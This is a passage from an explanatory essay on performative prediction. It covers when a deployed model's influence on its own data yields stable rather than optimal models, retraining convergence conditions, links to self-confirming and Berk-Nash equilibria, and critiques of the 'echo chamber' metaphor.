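| 0.986 | 0.0576 | −0.0083 | 0.0493 |
| 0.500 | 0.2500 | 0 | 0.2500 |
| 0.059 | 0.8333 | −0.7778 | 0.0556 |
| 0.014 | 0.9146 | −0.8653 | 0.0493 |

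The bank can compute only the first column of risks. If the default rate were constant, those would also be the performative risks, and switching to 0.059 would make the loss fifteen times as large. If R holds, the switch would not change the loss, and only 5.9% of borrowers would default. Under R, the prediction 0.014 is one of the two with the lowest performative risk, even though it has the highest risk on the present data.

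What counts as steering also depends on the prediction the bank currently deploys. If that prediction is 0.941, switching to 0.014 is worthwhile only if steering brings a very large gain. If it is 0.059, a small gain is enough, because 0.014 has only a slightly higher loss on the present data (0.0576 against 0.0556).

The example is extreme, since a real bank would presumably stop lending long before it expected 94% of its borrowers to default. It also assumes that the bank has only the data from its present deployment. A bank whose predictions had started at 0.6 and risen from there, and which had kept its records, would know that the default rate was once 63%, so it could reject a constant rate of 94.1%. It still couldn't establish what happens at low predictions. A map that follows R above 0.6 but stays at 63% for every lower prediction would fit the bank's whole history, and under that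 map 63% of borrowers would default when the bank predicted 0.059.

### What passing the check leaves open

A prediction can be correct for everyone who receives it even if its builders are wrong about why it is correct. Only 5% of applicants to the bank at 0.941 would default if it predicted 0, and the other 89 percentage points come from the response to its own predictions. The bank could easily overlook this response and conclude from its accurate prediction that its applicants are terrible risks.

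A stable model can also have higher risk than a model from a richer class on the same data. In the coin model (with μ = 0.2, as in the original example), suppose the builders ignore the feature X and predict a single probability for everyone. If they predict 50%, the outcome occurs half of the time overall, so no other single probability does better, and the model is stable in this small class. Its risk is 0.25. But the outcome occurs 70% of the time when X = +1 and 30% of the time when X = −1, so anyone who had recorded X could reduce the risk to 0.21. Unlike the gap due to steering, this is one the builders can discover without deploying anything new, by trying a richer class.

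The check compares average losses over a whole distribution, but builders only have samples. If the bank at 0.941 refits its prediction to 1,000 loans, random variation alone will typically move it by about 0.7 percentage points. The refitted prediction will also look better on those loans because it was chosen to fit them, so comparing the two predictions fairly requires new data. Small samples can also hide real instability. A prediction of 0.92 isn't stable, because it leads to a default rate of 93.4%. But with 100 loans, the standard error of the observed default rate is about 2.5 points, so the bank would often miss the 1.4-point gap.

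Sampling errors also carry over from round to round, because an error in one fit changes the deployed model and therefore the next data set. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) develops methods that account for this dependence, both for the model in each round and for the stable model that the rounds approach. For the bank at 0.941, with a slope of 0.3 and 1,000 loans per round, the dependence raises the typical prediction error only from 0.75 to 0.78 percentage points. In a linear problem with a feedback strength of 0.9, the typical error would more than double.

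Even a perfectly measured stable prediction may describe an outcome that nobody wants. Perdomo shows that the accurate predictions his methods find are often undesirable. In the bank example, the two accurate predictions have the same loss, even though one goes with sixteen times as many defaults as the other. Choosing optimal predictions instead of stable ones doesn't fix this. The two optimal predictions, 0.014 and 0.986, lead to default rates of about 5% and 95%, and they have the same squared loss because both outcomes are equally predictable. A bank that prefers fewer defaults has to include that preference in its objective.

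### Beliefs that nobody tests

Game theorists had already studied equilibria that survive because nobody sees the evidence against them. In a Nash equilibrium, each player has correct beliefs about what the others would do, including in situations that never arise. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) relaxes this requirement. Each player's strategy must be a best response to her beliefs, but those beliefs need to be correct only in situations that actually arise (the path of play). Players who repeat such an equilibrium never observe anything that contradicts their beliefs, however wrong they may be about situations that don't arise.

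In the game between builders and population, the population's replies to models the builders never deploy are off the equilibrium path. A stable model θ_PS is a self-confirming equilibrium for builders who believe that the data would be D(θ_PS) whichever model they deployed. This belief is correct at θ_PS, and under it no other model looks better.

A self-confirming model need not be stable, because self-confirming equilibrium allows different beliefs about what would happen if the builders deployed another model. For builders who know the coin's distribution map, the optimal model 1/3 is self-confirming but not stable. Even 0.2 is self-confirming for builders who are convinced that deploying any other model would shift the outcomes and make that model do worse. Stability corresponds to the belief that deploying another model would not change the outcomes' distribution.

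Fudenberg and Levine (2009) give a policy example in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*. An international agency sets policy for two countries, and a multinational firm has two units of capital to invest. Each unit yields 1 to the country and 2 to the firm if the country grants the firm a monopoly, and 3 to the country and 1 to the firm if the country makes it compete. The agency wants the highest total payoff, so competition (4 per unit) is better than monopoly (3 per unit).

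Suppose the agency has long told both countries to grant monopolies. In one period out of ten, one government refuses, and the firm moves both units to the other country. In the agency's records, countries that refused a monopoly got nothing, while countries that granted one generated 3 in most periods and 6 in the others, or 3.3 on average. The agency's econometricians conclude that monopolies are a good policy. But if both countries refused, the firm would have nowhere better to go, so it would keep investing in both, and each would generate 4.

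This case is more troubling than that of a bank that has tried only one prediction, because the agency does have data on refusals. But one country refusing alone has a different effect from both refusing together. A platform that tests a new model on a few users could make the same mistake if users affect one another. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues leave such spill-over effects for future work.

Fudenberg and Levine contrast this situation with the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's warning that a relationship estimated under one policy may stop holding when the government changes its policy to exploit it. In both cases someone has a false belief about an untried policy. If the belief is too optimistic, the government adopts the policy and the bad results eventually expose the mistake, but if it is too pessimistic, nobody tries the policy and the mistake can last indefinitely. The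 same asymmetry should apply to models. Builders who overrate a rival model will deploy it and see it fail, whereas the bank at 0.941 will keep rejecting 0.059 because of a risk of 0.833 that it would never incur.

In their account, players escape a bad self-confirming equilibrium by experimenting enough with actions off the equilibrium path, and more patient players have more reason to experiment. Theory can also help. If the agency knew the firm's payoffs, it could work out that the firm would keep investing without a monopoly. Similarly, a bank that knew its borrowers' finances well might be able to estimate how many would default at a lower interest rate before granting any loans at that rate. Its evidence would come from outside the data its model had produced.

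### Wrong models that fit best

In the comparison above, the builders' beliefs about the data were correct on the path. If we treat the predictive model itself as the belief, a stable point need not be a self-confirming equilibrium. A model from a narrow class can be wrong about the data its own deployment produces, as when the coin's builders ignored X.

Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, allow for this. Each player has a set of possible models of how her actions lead to outcomes, and the truth may lie outside the set. In a Berk-Nash equilibrium, her actions are optimal given her belief, and her belief puts all its weight on the models in her set that come closest to the truth. For a single player who chooses action x with probability σ(x), the distance of a model θ from the truth is

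K(σ, θ) = Σₓ σ(x) · E[ln(Q(y | x) / Q_θ(y | x))].

Here Q(y | x) is the actual probability of outcome y after action x, Q_θ(y | x) is the model's probability, and E is the average over the outcomes that actually follow x. This is a weighted version of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Since Q doesn't depend on θ, the closest model is also the one with the lowest logarithmic loss on the data from the player's own actions. Finding it is the same as one round of retraining under that loss.

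Each action's contribution to K is multiplied by the probability of taking it, so an action that the player never takes contributes nothing. Only her set of models, and not the data, restricts what she believes about that action. Esponda and Pouzo also show that if players learn by Bayes' rule and their behaviour settles down, it settles on a Berk-Nash equilibrium.

In one of their examples, a monopolist with no costs can charge a price of 2 or 10. Average sales are 34 at the low price and 2 at the high one, so the low price brings in 68 and the high price 20. The monopolist believes that sales fall in a straight line, a − bx, where x is the price. She considers only values of a from 33 to 40 and b from 3 to 3.5, which excludes the correct line, with a = 42 and b = 4.

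If she always charges 2, her best-fitting line is 40 − 3x. It correctly predicts sales of 34 at that price, but it also predicts sales of 10 at the high price, which would bring in 100, so she switches to the high price. If she always charges 10, every line that fits sales of 2 predicts at least 26 sales at the low price, so she switches back. The only equilibrium is to charge 2 with probability 35/36 and 10 with probability 1/36. She then believes that a = 40 and b = 10/3, and expects the same revenue from both prices.

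That belief is wrong about sales at both prices she charges. It predicts 33.3 where the average is 34, and 6.7 where the average is 2. A statistician with her sales records could reject her model, but she can't improve on it because no other line in her range fits better. This example has no self-confirming equilibrium. *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts* (2021) states that every such set of models has at least one Berk-Nash equilibrium but may have no self-confirming equilibrium.

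Esponda and Pouzo also give conditions under which a Berk-Nash equilibrium is self-confirming or Nash. If the player's set of models includes the truth, every Berk-Nash equilibrium is self-confirming, so her beliefs are right about whatever she observes. If all of her best-fitting models also make the same predictions for every action, including those she doesn't take, it is a Nash equilibrium. The bank at 0.941 could meet the first condition by considering both R and a constant default rate. It would still fail the second, because the two fit its data equally well but predict different outcomes at 0.059.

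Taking more varied actions helps with the second condition but doesn't guarantee the first. In another of their examples, an instructor praises students who do well and criticizes those who do badly. The students' performances are pure chance, so those who did badly tend to improve next time and those who did well tend to get worse. The instructor overlooks this and concludes that criticism helps and praise harms. He regularly takes both actions and sees their results, but he stays wrong because every model he considers leaves out the real explanation.

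A wrong model can also be harmless. Esponda and Pouzo describe a worker who faces progressive taxes but believes the rate on each extra unit of income is constant. In equilibrium, her estimate of that rate is right on average at the income she earns, so she works as much as she would if she understood the tax schedule. But a worker who mistakes her average tax rate for the rate on extra income works too much. Each worker has chosen the best-fitting model from her own set, and neither will see anything in her tax bills that gives her a reason to switch.

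When several equilibria exist, which one an agent reaches may depend on chance. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) studies an agent who is unsure which of two models is right, where each model recommends an action whose results make that model fit best. The agent uses Thompson sampling, which means drawing a model at random according to its current probability and acting as if it were true. Although this involves deliberate experimentation, the agent eventually settles on one of the two actions and becomes certain of the corresponding model. Either outcome can occur, and the paper derives the probability of each. Two agents who start with the same beliefs in the same environment can therefore become certain of different models, each supported by a long record of data.

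## Why a stable model is compared to an echo chamber

The comparison comes from *Outside the Echo Chamber*, in which Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic argue against settling for stability. They write that people in an online echo chamber are "reassured of their ideas by voicing them", but it is unclear whether those ideas are reasonable elsewhere. Similarly, a stable model has the lowest risk on the data it produces, but its performative risk may be far from the lowest possible. Earlier research on performative prediction had concentrated on reaching stable models. Miller and colleagues wanted to minimize performative risk directly, partly because they had found a problem whose only stable model is also the worst model available. They object that repeated retraining is myopic because the builders react to the last shift in the data without anticipating the next one.

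Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use the echo chamber metaphor to make a more modest point about the builders' evidence. They call it apt because "what we hear doesn't challenge our beliefs", and add that a model with a smaller loss may still exist. Their claim holds at every stable point, since the builders cannot refute the model with the data its deployment produces, but how much the model could be improved varies from problem to problem.

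The parts of the metaphor correspond to parts of the definition as follows, using the coin example (μ = 0.2 and b = 0.2).

| Echo chamber | Stable point | Coin example |
|---|---|---|
| The voice | The deployed model | θ = 0.25, which predicts 75% when X = +1 |
| The echo | The data its deployment produces | Y = 1 occurs 75% of the time when X = +1 |
| The reassurance | No other model in the class has a lower risk on these data | A risk of 0.1875, the lowest possible on these data |
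| The world outside | The data other models would produce | Data from θ = 1/3, on which that model's risk would be 0.1833 |

The comparison fits the first three rows well. When X = +1, the coin's outcomes exceed 50% by 25 percentage points, of which 20 come from the feature and 5 from the model's own influence. Part of the evidence for the prediction is therefore an effect of the prediction itself. Builders who overlook this make the same mistake as someone who counts his followers' agreement as independent support. But stability reassures builders only about how their model compares with the alternatives. The coin's builders who ignored X also had a stable model, but it was no better than guessing. They would know that their predictions were poor, even though they had no better model to switch to.

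"The world outside" is harder to identify for a model than for a person. Someone who leaves an echo chamber can check their ideas against facts that don't depend on what they say. Builders whose data react to every model have no such independent check, because any rival model would also be judged on data it had helped to produce. This is true even of the optimal model. In the coin example, the model's influence on the outcome rises from 5 points to 6.7 at the optimal θ = 1/3. Minimizing performative risk therefore means choosing the model that does best on the data it helps to produce, without removing its influence on that data.

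### Where the comparison misleads

A stable model need not be wrong or extreme, although in everyday speech, saying that people live in an echo chamber suggests that they are wrong and probably extreme. One of the three coins in the previous section had no feedback, so its stable model was also optimal, and its builders saw the same data as the builders of the other two. The label describes what the builders have evidence for, not how good their model is. Miller and colleagues write only that it is "not clear" whether the ideas are reasonable outside the echo chamber, but readers who know only the title of their paper may infer that the ideas are wrong.

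The metaphor also suggests that predictions reinforce themselves, so it fits poorly when predictions are self-negating, even though these have stable points too. In the election example, as with traffic forecasts, people moved against the forecast. The forecast of 50% was stable because the voters' reaction to it happened to produce exactly 50%. Negative feedback can also make a stable model more moderate. With b = −0.2, the stable coin model predicts 66.7% when X = +1, compared with 70% for the best model without feedback. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's version of the comparison still applies in these cases, because the data give no reason to change the stable forecast.

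The term "echo chamber" often implies that people's views become more and more extreme. A stable point is where such a process would stop. When the coin's builders retrain from θ = 0.2, each step is a fifth as large as the last, so there is some amplification, but it dies away. In a linear problem with a feedback strength above 1, each step would be larger than the last, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker and starts to howl. Escalation of that kind is a sign that retraining is moving away from a stable point. Retraining can also approach a stable point without any escalation. For example, builders who start at the coin's optimal model end up with a less extreme one.

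### Missing data and distrusted data

People in an echo chamber may hear contrary views and reject them. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen uses this point to distinguish echo chambers from epistemic bubbles in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* (2018). An epistemic bubble is a social structure that leaves out relevant voices, perhaps by accident. For example, someone who gets all his news from friends who are professors of aesthetics may hear about every new opera but miss his country's slide into fascism. An echo chamber is a community whose members deeply trust one another and actively distrust outsiders, and whose shared beliefs include reasons for this distrust.

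Epistemic bubbles and echo chambers call for different remedies. According to Nguyen, exposure to the missing information can pop a bubble, because its members have no prior reason to dismiss what they hear. In an echo chamber, exposure may achieve nothing or even backfire. He imagines a cult leader who teaches that ghosts from Mars control the minds of all outsiders and will make those outsiders deny it. Each denial confirms the leader's prediction, so his followers trust him more.

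By this standard, a stable model is much closer to a bubble. The definition of stability does not involve distrust. Builders who retrain accept whatever data they get, but they lack data from deploying other models. Nguyen notes that people commonly use "echo chamber" as a synonym for a bubble, and the machine-learning papers seem to follow that usage. An echo chamber in his sense would require something more, such as a bank that assumes its borrowers will default and deletes as errors any records that show otherwise.

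Even the comparison to a bubble is imperfect, because the data an undeployed model would produce don't exist yet. People in a bubble could hear the missing voices by picking up a different newspaper, but the builders can get the missing data only by using the model on real people and accepting the consequences.

Exposure doesn't always work either. It would work for the bank that correctly predicted a default rate of 94.1%, where a prediction of 5.9% would also have been correct. If the bank tried the lower prediction for everyone, 5.9% of borrowers would default, and retraining would keep the prediction there, so one trial would be enough to pop the bubble. But if the coin's builders tried the optimal model, retraining would pull them back to 0.25, even if they trusted the new data. They would have asked only which model fits those data best, instead of comparing the risk they had just measured,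 0.1833, with the 0.1875 they had before.

Nguyen's account of bubbles also explains why the agreement between a stable model and its data can seem more impressive than it is. He describes a believer in the Paleo diet who chooses trusted peers because they believe in it too. Even if each peer reached that view independently, their agreement should count for little, because the believer selected them for it. Retraining involves a similar kind of selection. Builders who retrain until the refitted model matches the deployed one will always find a match when they stop. Each further round brings a fresh sample and so measures the risk on the present data more precisely, but it gives no information about the risk of a rival model on the data that the rival's own deployment would produce.

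### Dong and Ratliff's echo chambers

*Which Echo Chamber?* (Dong and Ratliff, 2021) explicitly departs from the earlier usage and applies the term to different models. It defines an echo chamber as the region around a local performative optimum, which is a model with lower performative risk than all nearby models. The paper focuses on problems with several such regions, where the starting point determines which one the builders end up in.

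Dong and Ratliff's main example is a company that hires from two groups. Productivity has the same distribution in both groups, but the company sees only a noisy measure of it. One group makes up 30% of applicants at first. If its share of hires falls below 30%, fewer of its members apply in the next round, and if its share is higher, more of them apply, until they make up half of the applicants. Dong and Ratliff simulated this with 100 applicants per round and a model that the company adjusted slightly after each round. After 300 rounds, the group was still well represented if the initial model had favoured it, but its members had almost stopped applying if the initial model had disadvantaged it.

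In both runs the company ended up with nearly the same model, which used measured productivity and not group membership. Since productivity doesn't depend on the group, that model has the same expected loss in either applicant pool. A company that audited only its current model would find it fair and accurate, and would miss the effect of its earlier hiring on who applies. Representing that effect requires memory, which the basic framework lacks. Dong and Ratliff add it by treating the group's share of applicants as part of the model's state.

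The two usages differ because stability and local optimality require different slopes to be zero. At a stable point in the interior of the class, a small change to the model doesn't reduce its loss on the present data, whereas at a local optimum a small change doesn't reduce the loss once the data have reacted. For the coin at θ = 1/3, raising θ increases the loss on the present data at a rate of 0.133, but it also steers the data in a way that reduces the loss at the same rate, so the two effects cancel. At θ = 0.25, the rate on the present data is zero but the rate from steering is not.

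Dong and Ratliff prove that if steering has a weak enough effect near a local optimum, retraining in small steps from a nearby start quickly brings the model close to that optimum and keeps it there. The weaker the effect at the optimum itself, the closer the model gets. When that effect is small, stable models lie near local optima and the choice of usage hardly matters.

When steering matters more, the usages can even give different numbers of echo chambers. The bank with stable predictions at 0.059, 0.5 and 0.941 has three echo chambers in the sense of Miller and colleagues. It has two in the sense of Dong and Ratliff, because its performative risk has only two local minima, at 0.014 and 0.986. It makes little sense to assign 0.5 to the region around either minimum, because retraining leads away from it and it has the highest performative risk of all possible predictions.

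Dong and Ratliff's usage, unlike the original, reflects the fact that people drift into an echo chamber and that where they start affects which one they reach. But "echo chamber" is an odd name for the local optimum at the centre of the region. In the coin example, the optimal model exaggerates, so the data its builders get challenges their beliefs. The original usage therefore seems better suited to discussing what builders can learn from their data.

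### A trap or a safeguard?

Perdomo, who helped to introduce the metaphor in 2021, has since written a paper with Farina that presents stability as an achievement because it prevents a "runaway feedback loop", in which builders keep updating their models because a different one always does better on the latest data. Farina and Perdomo see it as good news that many standard learning algorithms lead to stable mixtures of models, however the population reacts, if builders choose at random among the models produced along the way.

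Nguyen uses "runaway credence" for the trust that members of an echo chamber give their leaders once nobody they trust contradicts them. Farina and Perdomo use "runaway" for a loop of updating that never settles, which need not make the predictions more extreme. For example, the forecaster facing R(p) = 1 − p alternates between forecasts of 0.9 and 0.1. Each misses by 80 percentage points, while the stable forecast of 0.5 doesn't miss at all, so stability is an improvement here.

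Both papers describe the same property, the inequality that defines a stable model. It guarantees that retraining will not produce a model that does better on the present data, so the builders can stop. But they may stop too early, because the inequality leaves out the data that deploying a different model would produce. Whether one calls this a safeguard or a trap depends on the alternative. A stable model takes less effort than endless updating and may have a much lower loss, but its loss is always equal to or higher than that of the performative optimum. Farina and Perdomo accept this second comparison too. They acknowledge that a stable solution can have the highest possible performative risk, and they ask under what conditions stable models would also be optimal.

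The echo chamber metaphor fits stable mixtures less well than single stable models, because a mixture can provide data about more than one model. Farina and Perdomo imagine a school department that draws a model at random from the mixture for each prediction about a student, who then reacts to that prediction and not to the mixture. If the department records which model it used each time, and students don't affect one another, it can estimate the performative risk of every model in the mixture. It still has no data from models outside the mixture.

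### Echo chambers on social media

The comparison does not depend on whether social media create echo chambers among their users, and the evidence on that question is mixed. Hartmann, Wang and colleagues (2024) reviewed 129 studies in *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research*. Studies of who connects with whom tended to support the echo chamber hypothesis, while surveys and studies of what people see tended to challenge it. In *Echo chamber dynamics on social media*, Diaz Ruiz (2026) attributes the mixed support partly to the hypothesis not being a single testable claim. Nguyen had raised a related problem with earlier studies. He argued that data showing people see news from both political sides are evidence against bubbles, but not against echo chambers in his sense, because their members may see the other side's news and dismiss it.

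Recent experiments and field data are also inconclusive. *Your Social Media Feed Is Built to Agree with You* (Auburn, 2026) describes an experiment with 163 people on simulated social media. Adding randomness to the feeds weakened the feedback loop and made participants more open to other views. By contrast, NDTV's *Social Media Algorithms May Show Users Content That Goes Against Their Beliefs* describes a study of 715 American users of X. Posts from accounts they followed generally matched their values, while those the platform's algorithm recommended tended to conflict with them. The researchers suggest that users often reply to argue with posts they dislike, and that the algorithm treats these replies as a sign of interest.

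The X study shows how much the two meanings of "echo chamber" can differ. Suppose a platform's model predicts that a user will reply to posts that annoy her, so the platform shows her more of them, and she replies as often as predicted. The model could be performatively stable, although the researchers did not test this. Its builders would see no reason to change it, even though her feed would be full of opinions she rejects.

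## When a stable model exists and when retraining finds it

Retraining converged for the coin and the toy bank, but in the election examples it could alternate forever, or no stable forecast existed. Perdomo and colleagues gave the first general conditions under which retraining converges. Roughly, the data must react weakly to changes in the model, relative to the curvature of the loss function.

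### Weak feedback

The conditions involve three numbers. The first, γ, is the strong convexity constant, written as α in the discussion of approximate stability. The slope of the loss in θ rises by at least γ for each unit that θ moves. The second, β, measures smoothness. If one data point moves by one unit, the slope of the loss in θ changes by at most β.

The third is the sensitivity ε, an upper bound on how far the data distribution moves per unit change in the model's parameters. Perdomo and colleagues measure this movement with the earth mover's distance, which treats each distribution as a pile of earth and takes the smallest average distance the earth must move to turn one pile into the other. The distribution map has sensitivity ε if the distance between D(θ) and D(θ′) is at most ε‖θ − θ′‖ for every pair of models, where ‖θ − θ′‖ is the ordinary distance between their parameters.

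In the toy bank, raising p by 0.1 raises the default rate by 2.5 percentage points. Turning the old distribution into the new one means moving 2.5% of borrowers from outcome 0 to outcome 1, a distance of 1, so the earth mover's distance is 0.025 and ε = 0.025/0.1 = 0.25. The squared loss (y − p)² has slope 2(p − y) in p, which changes by 2 per unit of either p or y, so γ = β = 2.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that, for any two deployed models θ₁ and θ₂,

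‖G(θ₁) − G(θ₂)‖ ≤ (εβ/γ) ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖.

Let g₁ = G(θ₁) and g₂ = G(θ₂) be the refitted models, and let d be the distance between them. Let F₁ and F₂ be the risks on the data from θ₁ and θ₂. The proof compares the slopes of F₁ and F₂ at g₂, in the direction from g₁ to g₂.

1. F₁ has its minimum at g₁, so its slope there is at least 0 in this direction. The slope rises by at least γ per unit of distance, so at g₂ it is at least γd.
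2. F₂ has its minimum at g₂, so a small step back towards g₁ cannot reduce it. Its slope at g₂ in the direction away from g₁ is therefore at most 0. (This step assumes that the class is convex, meaning that it contains every model on the line between g₁ and g₂.)
3. The two slopes at g₂ therefore differ by at least γd.
4. Both slopes are averages of the same quantity, the slope of the loss at g₂, over two different distributions. Turning one distribution into the other moves the data by at most ε‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ on average, and each unit of movement changes the slope by at most β. The two slopes therefore differ by at most εβ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖.
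5. Together, γd ≤ εβ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖, and dividing by γ gives the result.

Later papers write ρ for the ratio εβ/γ. If ρ is below 1, retraining shrinks the distance between any two models to at most ρ times its previous value. There can then be at most one stable model, because retraining would leave the distance between two stable models unchanged. A stable model also exists. Each retraining step is at most ρ times as long as the one before, so the steps add up to a finite distance and the models converge to a limit, which retraining leaves unchanged. This is Banach's fixed-point theorem. After t rounds, the distance to the stable model is at most ρᵗ times its initial value.

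The toy bank has ρ = 0.25 and the coin has ρ = 0.2, exactly the factors by which each round of retraining reduced the distance in those examples. At ρ = 0.2, five rounds are enough to reduce the distance to less than a thousandth of its starting value. This can take 66 rounds at ρ = 0.9 and 688 at ρ = 0.99.

The limit of 1 on ρ cannot be raised. Suppose the builders predict a single number θ under squared loss, and the outcome is always 1 + bθ. Retraining then gives G(θ) = 1 + bθ, and ρ = |b|. With b = 1, each round adds 1 to the prediction, and no stable model exists. With b = 1.5, the prediction −2 is stable, but builders who start at 0 get 1, then 2.5, then 4.75, moving further from −2 each time.

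However, ρ describes the worst pair of models in the class, so retraining can also converge when ρ exceeds 1. For the bank with two correct predictions, ρ is 1.35, the steepest slope of its default rate, but retraining converges from every starting point.

The theorem assumes that the builders refit exactly to an unlimited amount of data. For finite samples, Perdomo and colleagues could guarantee only that retraining gets close to the stable model, and only if ρ is below 1/2. This guarantee also requires a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of features. They also studied repeated gradient descent, which takes less computation because the builders take only a single gradient step on the latest data before deploying again. Their condition for its convergence was stricter than ρ < 1, and they asked whether the method really needs the stricter condition or whether their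 analysis was limited. According to Farina and Perdomo, later work proved that stochastic gradient descent, which takes a step after each new example, converges whenever ρ is below 1.

### What goes wrong without curvature or smoothness

Retraining can fail even when the data barely react to the deployed model, if the loss has no curvature. Perdomo and colleagues use the loss yθ, where θ lies between −1 and 1 and the outcome is y = εθ, with ε > 0. If the first model deployed is θ = 0.001, the outcome is slightly positive, so the loss is lowest at θ = −1. Deploying that model makes the outcome negative, so the loss is then lowest at θ = 1, and retraining keeps alternating between the two. The only stable model is θ = 0, which makes the outcome 0 and gives every model the same loss. Retraining never reaches it from any other starting point, however small ε is.

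Strong convexity can determine whether retraining converges at all, whereas in ordinary supervised learning it mostly affects how fast training finds the best model. Farina and Perdomo point out that two of the most common losses are not strongly convex. For example, the squared loss of a linear model, (y − θx)², does not depend on θ when x = 0. But the proof above uses only the curvature of the average loss, so a squared loss can still meet the condition if the features vary enough in the data each model produces.

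Smoothness matters for a similar reason. Perdomo and colleagues also construct a strongly convex loss with a kink, where a small change in the data can move the best fit from one side of the kink to the other. With a sensitivity of 0.1, retraining on this loss can make the model's parameter alternate between 2 and −5.

### Existence without convergence

A stable model can exist under much weaker conditions than retraining needs to find it. Perdomo and colleagues prove that one exists if the set of parameters is convex and compact (closed and bounded), the loss is continuous and convex in θ, and the distribution map has some finite sensitivity, however large. With a single parameter and a unique best fit, this follows from Simon's argument, because the graph of G is a continuous curve in a square and has to meet the diagonal. If several models can tie for the best fit, the proof uses Kakutani's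 theorem, which generalizes Brouwer's to functions that return sets of points. The linear loss meets all the conditions and has a stable model at 0, but retraining doesn't find it.

This result depends heavily on boundedness. When the outcome was 1 + θ, no prediction was stable. If the builders restrict predictions to the range from −10 to 10, retraining raises the prediction to 10, where it stays. The outcome is then 11, and 10 is the closest prediction the class allows. The model is stable only because of the limits, and it's wrong by 1 every time. With b = 1.5, the same limits add two stable models, at −10 and 10, to the one at −2. A stable model at the edge of its class may therefore reflect the builders' choice of limits more than the population.

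### The 2020 credit-scoring simulation

Perdomo and colleagues introduced the theorem in 2020 and illustrated it with simulated loan applicants. They selected 18,357 people from a public credit data set, and 45% of these people had defaulted. The bank predicted default by logistic regression on ten features. Applicants could change three of them: how much of their available credit they used, how many credit lines they had open, and how many real estate loans they had. Each applicant shifted these features by −εθ, the best response derived earlier, and their actual tendency to default stayed the same.

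The experiments used values of ε that included 0.01 and 80, and only 0.01 was small enough for the retraining theorem to apply. Retraining converged within a few rounds when ε was small and diverged when it was too large. In a smaller version of the experiment with two features, retraining ended close to the performative optimum when ε was small and oscillated when it was large. Repeated gradient descent also converged for small ε, but more slowly, even though none of the values met the condition in its theorem.

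The theoretical conditions therefore seem cautious, at least for this problem. But the researchers chose how applicants react in the simulation, and they used the whole data set as the population, so there was no sampling error. The experiment shows how retraining behaves under an assumed reaction and does not estimate how strongly real borrowers react.

### Cutoffs

The existence result fails when the data change abruptly. Suppose the builders choose a θ between 0 and 1 under squared loss, and the outcome is 0 if θ is above 1/2 and 1 otherwise. If they deploy any θ up to 1/2, the outcome is 1 and the best fit is 1. If they deploy a higher θ, the outcome is 0 and the best fit is 0. No model is its own best fit, so none is stable, and retraining alternates between 0 and 1 with a loss of 1 each time. No finite ε describes this map, because an arbitrarily small change in θ across 1/2 changes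 every outcome by 1. A performative optimum still exists at θ = 1/2, with a loss of 0.25.

Abrupt reactions are common because people often act on predictions by applying a cutoff. A doctor may treat patients whose predicted risk is above a cutoff, and a school may give extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cutoff. Two pupils with almost the same prediction can then have quite different chances of graduating, because only one gets help. Farina and Perdomo cite research that found such a jump in Wisconsin public schools.

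If pupils' predictions are spread out evenly, a slight change in the model moves only a few of them across the cutoff, and the distribution for the whole school changes only slightly. Farina and Perdomo's conclusion that the distribution map is discontinuous whenever people act on cutoffs therefore seems too strong. The map jumps when many people share the same prediction, as in the example above, where everybody does. Otherwise a cutoff may leave the map continuous but make it very sensitive to changes in the model, so that a stable model exists but ρ is well above 1.

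### How hard it is to find a stable model

When ρ exceeds 1 and the map is continuous, a stable model exists if the class is bounded and the loss is convex, but retraining may not find it. With one parameter, the builders can instead find it by deploying a model, checking whether refitting raises or lowers the parameter, and halving the remaining interval accordingly. Anagnostides and colleagues show that a comparable method is unlikely to work for many parameters, because finding even an approximately stable model is PPAD-complete once ρ slightly exceeds 1.

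PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution, because a path leads to one from a known starting point, but the path may be exponentially long. PPAD-complete problems, which include finding a Nash equilibrium, are the hardest in the class, and nobody knows an efficient algorithm for any of them.

The proof encodes other hard problems as problems about stability. Suppose someone wants a fixed point of a complicated continuous function T, which maps a bounded convex set into itself. Let the loss be half the squared distance between the parameters θ and a data point z, so that the best fit is the average data point. Then let the model θ produce the data point

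z = (1 − λ)θ + λT(θ),

where λ is a small positive number. Retraining returns this z, so

G(θ) − θ = λ(T(θ) − θ).

The model θ is stable exactly when T(θ) = θ, so any method for finding stable models would also find fixed points of T. The feedback in this problem looks mild, because if T stretches distances by at most a factor L, then ρ is at most 1 − λ + λL, and a small λ brings this bound as close to 1 as desired. But a smaller λ requires a more exact search for a stable model, since a gap of 0.01 between θ and T(θ) becomes a retraining distance of only 0.01λ.

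This trade-off explains why "slightly exceeds 1" depends on the tolerance, which is the largest first-order gap the builders accept. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that hard problems exist with ρ no higher than 1 plus the tolerance divided by about 0.0147. For a tolerance of 0.001, that bound is about 1.07. The result holds even when the loss is quadratic and the data shift linearly with θ. The difficulty then comes from the limits on each parameter, because without them, builders who knew how the data shift could solve a set of linear equations. If ρ exceeds 1 by much less than this, efficient methods exist, though plain retraining may fail.

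PPAD-completeness concerns computing time, but Anagnostides and colleagues also bound the number of deployments needed when builders don't know the distribution map. In the worst case, the number of times an algorithm must deploy a model and refit it to the resulting data grows exponentially with the number of parameters, even for a fixed tolerance. This result does not depend on any unproven assumption about PPAD, and faster computers would not reduce the number of deployments.

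Both results concern the worst case. They imply that no efficient method works for every population with ρ above 1, but the populations in real deployments may be much easier, as in the bank example with ρ = 1.35. Anagnostides and colleagues leave open how hard the problem is in the standard form of strategic classification, but suspect it may be easier.

### Choosing among several models at random

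All these difficulties concern a single stable model. If the builders may choose a model at random for each prediction, even the cutoff example has a solution. Suppose they use θ = 0.5 half of the time and θ = 0.51 the other half. The first always produces the outcome 1 and the second always produces 0, so half of the pooled outcomes are 1. The best single model on these pooled data is 0.5, with a loss of 0.25. The mixture's average loss is

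0.5 × (1 − 0.5)² + 0.5 × (0 − 0.51)² = 0.25505.

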